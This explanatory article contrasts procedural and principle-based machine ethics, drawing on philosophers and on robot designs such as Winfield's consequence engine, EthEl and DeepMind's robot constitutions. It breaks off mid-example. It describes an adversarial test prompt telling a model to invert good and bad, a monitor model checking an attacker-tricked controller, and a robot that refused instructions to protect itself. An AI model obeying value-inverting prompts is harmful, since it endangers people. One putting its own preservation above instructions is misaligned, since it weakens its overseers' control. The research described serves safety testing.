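# Procedural ethics in machines and how it differs from principle-based approaches

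## What makes an ethical approach procedural

Procedural ethics specifies in advance how to reach a moral decision or rule, and lets the procedure determine the content. Principle-based ethics, which philosophers also call substantive ethics, specifies in advance what is right, valuable or required, in the form of rules, duties or values. Lawyers and philosophers used this distinction long before robots existed. Engineers now face it too, because a machine that acts among people needs moral answers, a way to reach them, or some of each.

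Suppose a home robot has one free hour before it has to recharge, and two residents want its help. One is recovering from a hip operation and wants help with her exercises. The other is nearly blind and wants the robot to read him his letters. Each job takes more than half an hour, so the robot can't do both.

A designer who prefers principles might give the robot the rule "serve the greater medical need". The robot still has to find out some facts, but once it has them, the rule settles the outcome, and the hour goes to the exercises whenever the facts are the same. A designer who prefers procedures might have the robot ask both residents why they want the hour, check whether either gives way, and if neither does, alternate between them or draw lots. Someone who read the code for the lottery would know every step the robot would take but couldn't predict who would get the hour.

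Real principle-based designs are more elaborate than one rule about medical need. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019), a typical example, assumes that somebody has already chosen a set of ethically justified principles, arranges them in a hierarchy, and uses them to restrict what the machine may decide.

"Procedural ethics" is not a settled label in machine ethics, the field that tries to give machines explicit moral reasoning. Researchers there usually divide systems into top-down ones, whose designers encode moral principles and theories as rules, and bottom-up ones, which learn from data about human decisions. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (2023) adopts this division from earlier work by Allen and colleagues. It is separate from the division between principles and procedures, because a top-down designer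 can encode either a list of duties or a test for working out duties. Many people whose systems fit the definition of procedural ethics never use the term, so others often apply it to their work, and some cases are debatable.

### Norms about other norms

In *The Procedure of Morality*, the legal philosophers Herstein and Malcai (2024) start from law, where nobody doubts that procedural norms exist, and ask whether morality has them as well. They define a procedural norm by three features.

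A procedural norm is "second-order", which means it is a norm about other norms. Rules of evidence, for instance, guide a court in deciding whether someone has broken the criminal law, but they don't themselves forbid any crime. A procedural norm also concerns how an agent thinks about other norms, applies them or makes new ones. Finally, it is outcome neutral. It doesn't directly favour any particular result, though it may affect which result the agent reaches. For example, a criminal court may convict only if the evidence proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt. That standard affects many verdicts, but it gives no reason to think that a particular defendant is guilty or innocent.

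This is a fairly weak kind of neutrality. A high standard of proof predictably produces more acquittals than a low one, and a legislature may choose it for that reason. Herstein and Malcai accept this indirect influence. Calling a machine's procedure "neutral" in their sense therefore means only that it contains no direct instruction about the result, and its designers may still have had a good idea of what the result would be.

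Two kinds of rule resemble procedural norms but don't meet the definition. The first is a norm about other norms that is still substantive. "It is wrong to punish someone for a permissible act" refers to what morality permits, but Herstein and Malcai class it as substantive because it directly settles whether the punishment is wrong, however carefully the punisher deliberated. The second is a set of steps in a fixed order, such as a surgical protocol or a child's bedtime routine, where the steps concern surgery or going to bed rather than other norms. By the same reasoning, a robot whose code makes it knock, wait ten seconds and then enter a bedroom is following a substantive rule about privacy, even though the rule has stages.

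Herstein and Malcai sort procedural norms into norms for deliberating, for applying norms and for forming them. Their main example of a norm for deliberating concerns university committees that decide whether to give a lecturer a permanent post. Such committees ignore a candidate's emotional fragility, even though the candidate's well-being plainly matters and may outweigh the harm to the university from one mediocre appointment. One defence of this practice is that if committees weighed every reason in every case, they would keep appointing weak candidates out of kindness, because each such appointment does almost no damage. Academic standards would then slowly collapse, even though the committees had reasoned correctly about each case. A norm that excludes certain reasons from deliberation prevents this.

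Other norms for deliberating concern evidence. Herstein and Malcai borrow an example from the philosopher David Enoch in which a colleague has been spreading rumours about you. You pick a colleague at random to blame and happen to pick the culprit. Enoch holds that you have still wronged the culprit, because you had no good evidence. Such norms exist because moral agents have limited knowledge, and no one would need them if everyone knew all the facts and all the moral truths.

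Some norms govern how people apply other norms. A journal editor should not rule on a paper by her own doctoral student, whatever the paper's quality. Someone who is free to end a relationship should, at least sometimes, hear the other person out first. Hearings bring out information, but Herstein and Malcai think they matter even when the listener already knows everything relevant, because listening expresses respect.

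Votes and lotteries are examples of norms for forming norms. In one hypothetical case, the founders of a charity disagree about whether to fight extreme poverty or infectious disease. Fighting poverty is stipulated to be the morally better choice, but the founders vote to fight disease. The vote gives the charity's chief executive a reason to fight disease that did not exist before. If two people have equal claims to something that can't be divided, a lottery similarly creates a reason to prefer one of them where there was none.

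The home robot's instructions contain more than one of these. Asking both residents to explain themselves is a norm of hearing. Drawing lots forms a new norm ("this hour goes to him"). Herstein and Malcai's lottery is for people with equal claims, so a designer who has the robot draw lots has already judged that exercises after a hip operation and a blind man's letters matter about equally. Alternation is harder to classify. It doesn't settle who deserves the hour in general, but once one resident has had a turn, it directly determines who goes next, and it closely resembles a substantive principle of equal shares over time.

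A procedure can lead to a wrong act, which raises the question of how morality can require anyone to follow it. Herstein and Malcai consider a hospital manager whose moral duty is to settle ethical dilemmas on the advice of an ethics committee. The committee approves a dangerous clinical trial that ought not to go ahead, so the manager has both a duty to decide as the committee advises and a duty to stop the trial. They argue that both duties count but neither is absolute, even though each can seem so when considered alone. The duty to follow the committee can seem absolute because a manager who took its advice only when she agreed with it might as well not have a committee. Either duty can give way, and which one should do so in a particular case is a further moral question.

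Someone has to answer that further question for a machine beforehand. Suppose the draw gives the hour to the man with the letters, and a minute later the other resident falls. If the robot keeps reading, its designer has given the lottery an authority that Herstein and Malcai don't claim for any procedure. If the designer adds "an injury overrides the draw", the robot has a principle again, and the lottery applies only within the limits of that principle.

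### Procedures that generate morality

Herstein and Malcai say that they offer no mechanism for producing basic moral principles. Their account is compatible with the view that some moral norms are valid whatever procedure anyone follows. Other philosophers derive the principles themselves from a procedure, and several machine designs borrow from their work.

Immanuel Kant's procedure is a test that a person can run alone. It applies to a maxim, the rule an agent acts on, which names the act, the circumstances and the purpose. The test is whether the agent could at the same time will that everyone act on the maxim, as a universal law. Suppose a human carer's maxim is "When two residents want my time, I give it to whoever complains loudest, to keep the house quiet." If every carer did this and everyone knew it, residents would learn to complain, and no house would be quiet. On one common reading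 of Kant, the maxim fails because its purpose can't be achieved once everybody adopts it. Kant's test contains no list of forbidden acts, which is part of why several researchers have tried to write it out in formal logic.

John Rawls, the American political philosopher, imagined an agreement instead. In his "original position" a group of people must choose the basic principles of justice for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they know general facts about psychology, economics and biology, and they know certain fundamental interests that all people have. They do not know their own class, race, gender, talents or religion, or even what they value in life. They receive a list of the main conceptions of justice in the philosophical tradition and must agree on one. Rawls argued that they would choose equal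 basic rights for everyone, together with fair equality of opportunity and a guaranteed minimum of income and other all-purpose means. (His name also comes up in work on self-driving cars, because of maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst-off person fares best.)

The result depends heavily on what the parties know. Rawls contrasts his approach with that of John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher whose social contract takes place among people who know everything about themselves, including how much property they own. Locke supposed that most of them could rationally give up their equal political rights in return for the benefits of political society. The outcome he considered legitimate was a constitutional monarchy in which only a small class of propertied men could vote. Rawls added the veil of ignorance because he thought wealth, race and gender were bad reasons for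 deciding who has political rights, which is a moral judgement he made before the procedure started.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas replaced the solitary test with a discussion. DeSouza (1998), in *Models of Moral Philosophy*, describes how Habermas's "discourse ethics" works. In everyday life people follow norms without examining them. When someone challenges a norm, its defenders have to give reasons for it. The norm is valid only if everyone it affects can accept the consequences and side effects that its general observance would have for everyone's interests, and prefers these to those of the known alternatives. Habermas calls this principle (U), for universalization. The discussion has to meet ideal conditions: anyone may join, all have equal rights to take part, speakers are truthful, and nobody coerces anyone.

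Habermas wanted to justify these conditions without relying on a moral belief that someone could reject, so he argued that anyone who seriously tries to convince others by argument already presupposes them. For example, a person who argues that others should have no right to argue contradicts that claim by arguing for it.

### Perfect, imperfect and pure procedures

A fair procedure doesn't always make its result right. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) distinguished three cases by whether a correct answer exists independently of the procedure and whether the procedure is guaranteed to produce it.

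Rawls illustrates perfect procedural justice with the example of cutting a cake, assuming that the fair division is an equal one. If the person who cuts the cake takes the last piece and wants as much as possible, that person will cut equal pieces. The standard of fairness exists before the procedure, and the procedure is certain to meet it as long as the cutter can cut accurately. Rawls thought such cases were rare in practical life.

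Imperfect procedural justice also has an independent standard for the correct result, but no procedure that always meets it. Rawls's example is a criminal trial. The correct result is a conviction if and only if the defendant committed the offence. Courts design their rules to determine whether the defendant did, but a court can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person.

Pure procedural justice has no independent standard for a fair outcome. Rawls's example is gambling. If people voluntarily make a series of fair bets and no one cheats, the final distribution of money is fair, whatever it is. The entry *Procedural justice* (2014), in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, makes the same point with a lottery, where the procedure makes the outcome just, and contrasts it with the cake and trial cases, where the justice of the outcomes determines whether the procedure is just.

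The home robot can fall under any of these. If each resident's job did fit into half an hour, and equal time were the fair result, one resident could divide the hour and the other could choose a part. If the hour should go to whoever has the greater medical need, questioning both residents is like holding a trial. It usually leads to the right answer, but sometimes the more articulate person wins undeservedly. If their claims are equal, the draw is a pure procedure, and the loser can complain only that the draw was flawed.

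Rawls held that a pure procedure makes an outcome fair only if someone actually carries it out. Almost any distribution of money could have resulted from fair bets, so that possibility alone does not make a distribution fair. Likewise, a programmer cannot justify skipping the draw and having the robot always serve the woman with the hip operation on the ground that she might have won.

This condition is hard to reconcile with the original position, because nobody has ever stood behind the veil of ignorance. Rawls designed the original position to apply pure procedural justice at the highest level, to the choice of the principles of justice themselves. Ronald Dworkin, among others, objected that a hypothetical agreement binds no one. The answer in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that the original position is a thought experiment to help people work out what follows from convictions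 they already hold about fairness, and was never meant to bind anyone. That defence seems reasonable, but it would mean that much of the imagined agreement's moral force comes from convictions built into the set-up.

### Taylor's objection

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor thinks every procedural theory depends on a conception of the good. In *Lo justo y el bien* ("The Just and the Good"), Taylor (1990) asks what obliges anyone to follow the chosen procedure. He argues that any answer has to appeal to some view of human life and what is valuable in it, and that such a view is a conception of the good. On his account, modern philosophers came to prefer procedures because they valued the freedom to govern oneself by one's own reasoning rather than follow nature or tradition. Taylor credits Kant with acknowledging this kind of foundation, since Kant openly based his ethics on the dignity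 of rational beings. Later theorists, Taylor says, relied on the same foundation but no longer recognized it.

Taylor argues against Habermas in a reply published alongside DeSouza's essay. He grants, for the sake of argument, that someone who shuts others out of a discussion contradicts himself, but asks why that should stop a person who believes something far more important is at stake, such as a classless society or the victory of the true faith. People today already believe in human dignity and universal rights, he says, and this is why a norm that everyone can accept appeals to them. Taylor also asks who belongs in the discussion. A revolutionary might exclude class enemies, and a defender of animal rights might want to count creatures that cannot argue. The procedure cannot settle who takes part in it, because it needs participants before it can start.

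Habermas replied, as DeSouza reports, that moral theory can explain what an impartial judgement is but should not try to answer the question "why be moral?". People learn the answer to that through upbringing and shared life. He also deliberately limited his theory to norms that are equally good for all, because modern societies contain many incompatible ideas of a good life and no authority to choose between them. Taylor replies that real decisions mix justice with everything else people care about, and that the sharp distinction between the right and the good belongs to one strand of modern Western thought. An Aristotelian or a follower of Thomas Aquinas would have no reason to accept that distinction.

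Taylor's argument is strong against anyone who presents a procedure as free of values. The home robot's lottery gives each resident one ticket, which already expresses a view about equality. It excludes the dog and the daughter who visits on Sundays and pays for the robot. But principles and procedures still differ. "Everyone who lives here counts equally" is a value, but it leaves open who gets the hour in a way that "serve the greater medical need" does not. A procedural design can rely on fewer and more general moral assumptions, which it builds into the procedure rather than into a rule about who should benefit. Whether those assumptions are easier to agree on has to be argued case by case.

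### Algorithms, decision procedures and ethics forms

The word "procedure" also covers several things that have little to do with procedural ethics. Algorithms are the easiest to confuse with it, because every computer program follows steps. In *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, Stenseke and Balkenius programmed three ethical algorithms to compare the computing time that deontology (the ethics of duties) and consequentialism (the ethics of results) require. Both theories were still about what is right, even when they ran as step-by-step code.

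A utilitarian calculator may run through many steps, but its ethics is not procedural, because what counts as good is settled before it starts. *Towards an ethics calculator for use by an AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes one for a future artificial general intelligence. The machine would choose whatever maximises expected long-term value, which the post defines as usefulness in supporting life and net positive experiences, with an allowance for upholding rights. Taylor, however, counts utilitarianism as procedural, because utilitarians take whatever goods people happen to want and add them up. Rawls's view is more useful for sorting machines. He holds that a utilitarian has an independent standard, the greatest net balance of satisfaction, and treats institutions as more or less imperfect means of reaching it.

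Philosophers also distinguish a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right, from a decision procedure, which is the steps an agent follows to choose. Askell (2017), in *Act utilitarianism*, explains why the two can differ. Act utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. Someone who tried to calculate this before every small choice would often do worse than someone who followed simple maxims, so act utilitarianism can itself imply that people should seldom use it to make decisions. *Decision Procedures for Artificial Moral Agents*, a short workshop paper from the machine learning conference NeurIPS, adds that the best decision procedure depends on the agent's capacities, and that some machines should therefore decide differently from humans.

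Every agent that chooses has some decision procedure, whatever its moral theory, so having one does not make act utilitarianism procedural. A robot might follow the habit "help whoever asked first" only because its designer expects the habit to produce the most well-being over a year. Well-being is then still the standard for judging the habit. The decision procedure and the standard of rightness coincide only in pure procedures, such as the lottery between equal claims, where following the steps properly makes the result right.

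Finally, researchers who study human subjects often use "procedural ethics" to mean the application forms, consent sheets and committee approvals that a study needs before it can begin. The committee in Herstein and Malcai's hospital example resembles the committees that grant these approvals. A robotics laboratory can pass such a review with any kind of machine, including one that does no ethical reasoning.

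### What to ask of each system

Since the label determines so little about a system, it helps to ask the same questions of each one. One question is whether the procedure takes place at design time, when people build and configure the machine, or at run time, when the machine acts. The two residents could meet, agree on a timetable and load it into the robot. The timetable would come from a procedure, but the robot would only follow it as a fixed rule, much as a robot with written principles does. A robot that questions the residents and draws lots each afternoon is procedural at run time.

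Someone also has to choose a procedure's inputs: who takes part, which options are considered, what information counts, and what happens if the procedure produces a tie or a terrible result. Even the formula that combines votes into one result may carry moral commitments. Taylor would look for the unstated goods in these inputs, and the more a designer builds into them, the less the procedure itself determines.

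It also matters whether the result counts as right because the procedure produced it. When the robot questions the residents to find out who has the greater need, a doctor who examines them both can show that it chose wrongly. But the doctor's examination has no bearing on the result if the robot has drawn lots between equal claims, and only the draw can be checked.

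## Robots that follow written principles

Most robots that researchers have built to behave ethically follow written principles. Builders who prefer this design mostly give practical reasons. People can read a principle before the robot leaves the laboratory, engineers can sometimes prove that the software applies it correctly, and the principle helps explain what the robot did. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues put the ethical reasoning in a separate software layer that moderates the robot's other decisions.

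The best-known principles for robots come from Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942). A robot must not harm a human or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with that first law, and it must protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) retells the plot, in which a robot called Speedy is ordered to fetch fuel on Mercury but senses danger at the fuel pool and circles it. Speedy stops only when a human deliberately walks into danger and the first law takes over. Under a strict ranking, Speedy would have gone straight to the fuel, because obedience outranks self-preservation. In the story, the laws work more like forces of varying strength, which can cancel out. Engineers who write principles for real robots still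 have to choose between ranking them strictly and weighing them against each other.

### The consequence engine

Winfield, Michael and colleagues write in *Machine Ethics* that nobody has seriously proposed that real robots should follow Asimov's laws. But Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, has implemented something close to two of them. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a small wheeled robot a "consequence engine", a program that predicts the result of each action the robot could take.

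The robot's ordinary task was to reach a target while avoiding a hole. Other small robots stood in for humans and headed for the hole. They were programmed to steer away from obstacles, so the first robot could save one by getting in its way.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes how the engine intercepts the robot's normal choice of action and runs every available action through an internal simulation of the robot and its surroundings. The engine then scores the predicted outcome for each actor: 0 if the actor is safe, 4 if it is in a collision, and 10 if it falls into the hole. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine allows the safe actions and the robot continues its task. Otherwise, it allows only the actions that are least bad for the human.

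Suppose a human is heading for the hole, and the robot can carry on to its target, stop, or cross the human's path. The first two actions score 10 for danger to the human, and the third scores 4 because the robot and human might collide. The robot normally has to avoid collisions, but here the engine rules out every action except crossing the human's path.

The physical robots used a weighted sum instead of the design on paper. The program scored each action by how near it brought the robot to its target and to the humans, and by whether it endangered the robot or a human. The robot took the action with the highest score. The weights made a human in danger count for more than the task.

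When one human was in danger, the robot diverted the human in every run. When two were in danger, it saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%. The robot never fell into the hole. Dennis and colleagues attribute the variation to noise and starting conditions, which affected who moved first and whether the robot had time to reach both humans.

Some of the failures looked like indecision. Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, shows a run in which the robot turns back and forth between the two humans and saves neither. As Dennis and colleagues describe it, the score doesn't reward finishing a rescue the robot has already begun, which may be why small changes in the humans' positions could make the robot turn round.

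Winfield says the robot appears to implement Asimov's first and third laws, but doesn't claim that an ethicist would accept it as ethical. The philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who read the work, called the robot's ethics consequentialist. She thought most moral theories give some weight to consequences, so the robot could at least attend to "one kind of moral consideration". In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield writes that the robot reasons about ethics in a limited sense but can't choose its rules or justify its decisions afterwards.

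The engine is principle-based like a utilitarian calculator, however many steps it runs through, because its designers decided in advance that a fall is worse than a collision and that humans take priority over robots.

### What model checking proved

A robot that has succeeded in every trial so far may still fail in the next one. Dennis and colleagues therefore rebuilt the consequence engine so that it could be model checked. In model checking, one program explores every possible run of another and tests whether some statement holds in all of them.

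Their version uses a strict order of priority instead of a weighted sum. It takes the actors in order, humans first, and for each actor *h* keeps an action *a* only if

S(*a*, *h*) ≤ S(*a*′, *h*) for every other available action *a*′,

where S adds up the severity scores of the outcomes that the simulation predicts for *h*. The actions that survive go through the same filter for the next actor, the robot. If several remain, the robot picks the one that brings it nearest its target.

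The model checker needed a finite world, so Dennis and colleagues replaced the laboratory floor with a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step. At each step, each of two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

They proved that the robot always reached its target. They couldn't prove that no human ever fell into the hole, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and the human. They did prove that if the robot believed that a human was in danger and that it had a safe path to that human, the human never fell in. This held for both humans, which was partly luck. When both headed for the hole at once in this grid, the hole always blocked the robot's path to the second human, so the robot never had to choose between them.

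In a further analysis, the first human never fell in, while the second fell in with a probability of 0.71875. The robot always moved first to a far corner, the safe square nearest its target, and from there it often couldn't reach the second human. It therefore protected the first human more reliably, though nobody had decided that this human's life mattered more.

Dennis and colleagues also tested the engine without a grid by giving it four abstract actions. Each could lead to any combination of four outcomes: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a collision for the human and a collision for the robot. The model checker covered all 65,536 combinations across the four actions. It proved, for instance, that the engine selects an action it predicts will put the human in the hole only if it predicts the same result for every other action.

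The proof is much stronger evidence than a series of trials, but it covers less. It shows that the engine follows its order of priorities, given its predictions. It doesn't show that the predictions are right or that the order is a good one, and it applies to the rebuilt program, not to the laboratory robots. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their system assumes somebody else has already decided the ethical priorities.

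### A principle learned from cases

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, looked for a way to set such priorities without simply inventing them. Their system EthEl reminds an elderly patient to take medicine. If she refuses, EthEl must either accept her decision or notify an overseer, usually a doctor.

The Andersons used three duties from medical ethics. Nonmaleficence is the duty not to harm the patient, beneficence is the duty to promote her welfare, and respect for autonomy is the duty not to interfere with her decisions. All three are "prima facie" duties, meaning each holds unless a stronger one overrides it. Such a list gives no way to decide what to do when the duties conflict.

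To find out, the Andersons used a similar dilemma, in which a patient has rejected a treatment and a health-care worker must either accept the decision or try once more to change the patient's mind. For each option they scored every duty from −2 (severely violated) to +2 (fully satisfied), which gave 18 possible cases. They took the right answers from a published discussion of such cases, assuming that ethicists agreed on them.

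A learning program received four of these cases, and the same four reversed as examples of wrong answers. It started from the rule that every action is preferable to every other, and narrowed the rule until it fitted all the right answers and none of the wrong ones. The resulting principle was that a health-care worker should challenge a refusal if the refusal isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would involve any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. The principle gave the accepted answer in the other 14 cases. As far as the Andersons knew, nobody had stated it before.

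EthEl applies the principle to medicine, replacing "try again" with "notify the overseer". The doctor enters when the dose is due, how much harm missing it could do and how soon, how much good taking it could do, and how soon that benefit would be lost. The system uses these figures to calculate how the scores change over time.

In an example with invented numbers, a patient refuses a tablet due at noon while still drowsy from an anaesthetic, so her refusal isn't fully autonomous. The doctor has entered the harm from missing it as "considerable", worth 2 points, and developing over four hours. If the harm grows evenly, staying silent loses half a point of nonmaleficence every hour, and notifying the doctor gains half a point.

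| Time | Nonmaleficence if EthEl stays silent | Nonmaleficence if EthEl notifies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 p.m. | −0.5 | +0.5 | 1 |
| 2 p.m. | −1 | +1 | 2 |
| 4 p.m. | −2 | +2 | 4 |

Suppose also that notifying scores −1 on autonomy and staying silent scores +1, a difference of −2 throughout. If a violation counts only once it reaches one full point, EthEl notifies the doctor at two o'clock. It does so because, under the learned principle, any violation of nonmaleficence is enough when a refusal is less than fully autonomous. Adding the two differences at that moment would instead give zero, a tie.

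If the tablet were a vitamin whose small benefit was worth 1 point, and missing it caused no harm, the beneficence score for staying silent could never fall below −1. The principle lets EthEl challenge a refusal only when the violation is severe, so EthEl would accept this one however long it lasted.

The Andersons don't describe their work as procedural, but part of it fits the definition. They chose a method for finding the principle and let the results determine its content. The method is to collect cases on which experts agree, generalise from them, test the result on new cases, and refine it. They credit John Rawls's early work on "reflective equilibrium", in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. All of this happens during design, so when a patient refuses her tablet, EthEl only applies a fixed principle.

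The result can't be better than the agreement it starts from. The Andersons later asked five ethicists to judge the decisions of another of their systems, GenEth. Winfield, Michael and colleagues report that agreement ranged from 75% to 100% across different kinds of dilemma. The most contested kind was whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment, the dilemma EthEl's principle came from. The doctor also enters information only about the medicine, so EthEl has little basis for telling a drowsy refusal from a considered one.

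Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two efforts to equip real robots with moral principles, one by the Andersons and one by Winfield. Winfield, Michael and colleagues later counted five demonstrations of ethical robots, all in constrained laboratory settings. One of these robots refused instructions if carrying them out would harm it.

### Constitutions for robots run by language models

In 2009, roboticists said they couldn't build Asimov's laws into a robot because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind quote this remark to show what has changed. A large language model can now plan a robot's actions, and a developer can put rules in ordinary English at the start of its prompt. Sermanet and colleagues call such a set of rules a robot constitution.

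An earlier set of rules, from 2024, was written by hand for a language model that criticised its own plans for a robot. Sermanet and colleagues thought hand-written rules would miss too many rare dangers, so they had AI models generate rules, starting from photographs of ordinary homes and offices taken by robots and by people wearing cameras. One model suggested a dangerous change to the scene, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and another edited the picture. The first model then wrote safe and unsafe instructions for a robot in that scene, along with rules to prevent the unsafe ones. One rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

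This produced far more rules than were needed. The most successful way of combining them was to have a model go through the list and add a rule only if the constitution didn't already cover it and it caused no ethical conflict with the rest.

In the last step, amendment, a model invented a situation in which following a rule would be a mistake, rewrote the rule to deal with it, and repeated the process. Asimov's first law, for example, would stop a robot surgeon from cutting into a patient to save her life, so the amended law tells the robot to minimise harm. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit the final text before any robot uses it. They don't recommend one constitution for every robot, since a factory might want its robots to freeze whenever a person comes near, but a hospital might need them to keep working.

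To compare constitutions they built the ASIMOV benchmark, which describes or shows a situation and asks whether an instruction is undesirable or, if there is a constitution, whether the instruction violates it. Some questions come from hospital injury reports and others from science fiction. The score is the percentage of answers that match human judgements. Each constitution also faced an "adversary" test, in which the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good but still to obey its constitution. Some of the results for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro were:

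| Constitution | Normal | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, amended ten times | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Two rules about what a good person would do, amended once | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The generated constitution had the best average, but most of its lead came from the adversary test. In normal use it scored about four points higher than no constitution and slightly lower than the two rules about a good person. The adversary comparison is also biased towards constitutions. A model with no constitution had to say whether an instruction was undesirable just after being told to reverse its idea of what is desirable, so it would be expected to score low if it did as it was told.

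Sermanet and colleagues reasonably conclude from the adversary test that short, general rules depend on the model's own sense of right and wrong. "Do what a good person would do" means something different to a model with bad values than to one with good values, while "Do not exit the fenced area" means the same to both.

In another test, they used a second model to check the commands of a self-driving robot's main model, which they assumed an attacker had already tricked. The test covered only seven situations. The second model caught the dangerous command every time with some generated constitutions, but also with careful prompting and no constitution.

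### From judging instructions to respecting limits

The first ASIMOV benchmark measured whether a model could recognise a bad instruction. A robot also has to respect the limits of its own body, which proved harder. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested this with a second version, ASIMOV-2.0, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* In one part, a model received a picture and a rule such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and had to point to the objects it could safely pick up. Pointing to an object outside the limit counted as a violation.

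The leading models of September 2025 named dangers described in text with an average accuracy of 92.3%, but they violated the physical limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. They did worst on rules about the shape and type of the robot's gripper. A rule about weight contains no difficult moral terms, but to follow it the model has to estimate from a picture how heavy something is, and a constitution can't supply that estimate. Jindal and colleagues found that models broke fewer rules when they had more time to reason before answering, and that training them to reason about such limits helped further.

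Scores for following safety instructions had risen sharply by the summer of 2026. On July 30, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans a robot's actions and leaves the movements to other software. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) reproduces the company's safety chart, in which ER 2 follows safety instructions 97.9% of the time. Its predecessor, ER 1.6, scored 47.2%. Two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 95.9% and 91.4%. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed work only when the area was clear.

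The same release introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for robots that carry out long tasks. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the benchmark measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a human for help when it is uncertain. Asking for help when uncertain is closer to a procedural norm than to a principle.

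*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots after they leave the factory, calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, because high scores on it don't certify a whole system or settle what a particular robot may do at a particular site. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the model for safety-critical work such as health care, a warning that seems to rule out EthEl's job.

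### Conflicts, vague words and unforeseen cases

A strict order of priority is the simplest way to deal with conflicting principles and the easiest to verify, but it can produce absurd results. Dennis and colleagues' engine ranks protecting humans from every listed harm above protecting the robot, so it would let the robot fall into a hole rather than brush against someone. They acknowledge that a robot should perhaps be allowed to come too close to a human if that prevents its own destruction, and that their system can't express this exception.

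Weights can make a serious loss to the robot count for more than a slight inconvenience to a person, but somebody has to choose them. Winfield's group set them by hand, and the Andersons derived a principle from experts' judgements. In both cases, a person affected by the robot could reasonably ask why it uses those weights rather than others.

Neither method helps when two claims are equal, as they were for the two humans near the hole. In the grid, the robot was more likely to save one human than the other because it preferred a far corner. A designer could instead have the robot draw lots between the humans and keep to the result, which might also stop it from dithering. The robot would still follow the principle that humans come first, and would use this procedure only in cases that the principle leaves open.

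Vague words cause a different problem. In a live test over a video call, Sermanet and colleagues asked a model with a generated constitution whether various instructions were allowed. It correctly objected to using a knife on a hand, since one of its rules was to avoid harming living things. It also objected to cutting a banana, which it took for a fragile item, and an egg, which it took for a living thing. Objecting to cutting the banana was plainly a mistake, but Sermanet and colleagues hesitate to say the same of the egg because people disagree about using animals for food.

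More specific rules leave less to interpretation, but they make a constitution longer. The constitution with the best average score ran to almost 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel. Few people would read all of it, and writing a constitution in plain English loses much of its advantage if nobody reads it. A version with 32 rules and about 12,500 characters seems like a better choice, since it scored 82.3%, only two points less.

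The usual way to handle cases nobody foresaw is to add exceptions to the rules, and amendment is a way of finding those exceptions automatically. Five rounds of amendment raised the average score of one generated constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%, but Asimov's laws did worse after ten rounds than before any. Sermanet and colleagues also noticed that amended rules tended to become wordy and similar. They conclude that no constitution can be perfect and that a robot will always need common sense to interpret one. This seems right, but it weakens the case for written principles, because nobody wrote the common sense down or can inspect it as they can a rule.

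If people can easily correct a robot's rules, they can also easily corrupt them. In a later experiment, a robot waved its arms to stop a person from pressing the wrong button, but a trivial change to its program would have made it compete with the person instead of helping. Sermanet and colleagues propose keeping the constitution in a separate, guarded "safety brain" that checks every command before the robot moves, though they haven't built a full version. It is also unclear who should write the rules. Some researchers develop them in stages with experts, and others ask the public to choose principles for an AI model.

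Still, the mistake about the banana shows why engineers keep returning to written principles. The model's output included the rule it had applied, number 35, and the reason for applying it. Anyone watching could see that the rule was reasonable but misapplied, and could add a line saying that food on a chopping board is there to be cut.

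## Testing a robot's reasons with Kant's universal law

Someone writing a constitution for a delivery robot could include the rule "never send a false emergency signal", but only if they anticipated the need for it. A robot that applies Kant's universal law test can derive the same prohibition without being given the rule.

### A false emergency at a crossing

Suppose a city's traffic lights turn green for ambulances, which broadcast an emergency code. A delivery robot is running late, and its radio can broadcast the same code.

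The tester first states the robot's maxim: "When I am late and reach a red light, I will signal a false emergency to get priority." The tester then imagines that everyone acts on this maxim, so that every late vehicle in the city signals a false emergency at every red light. A human driver can only imagine this, but a company that loads the same program into ten thousand robots comes fairly close to making it happen.

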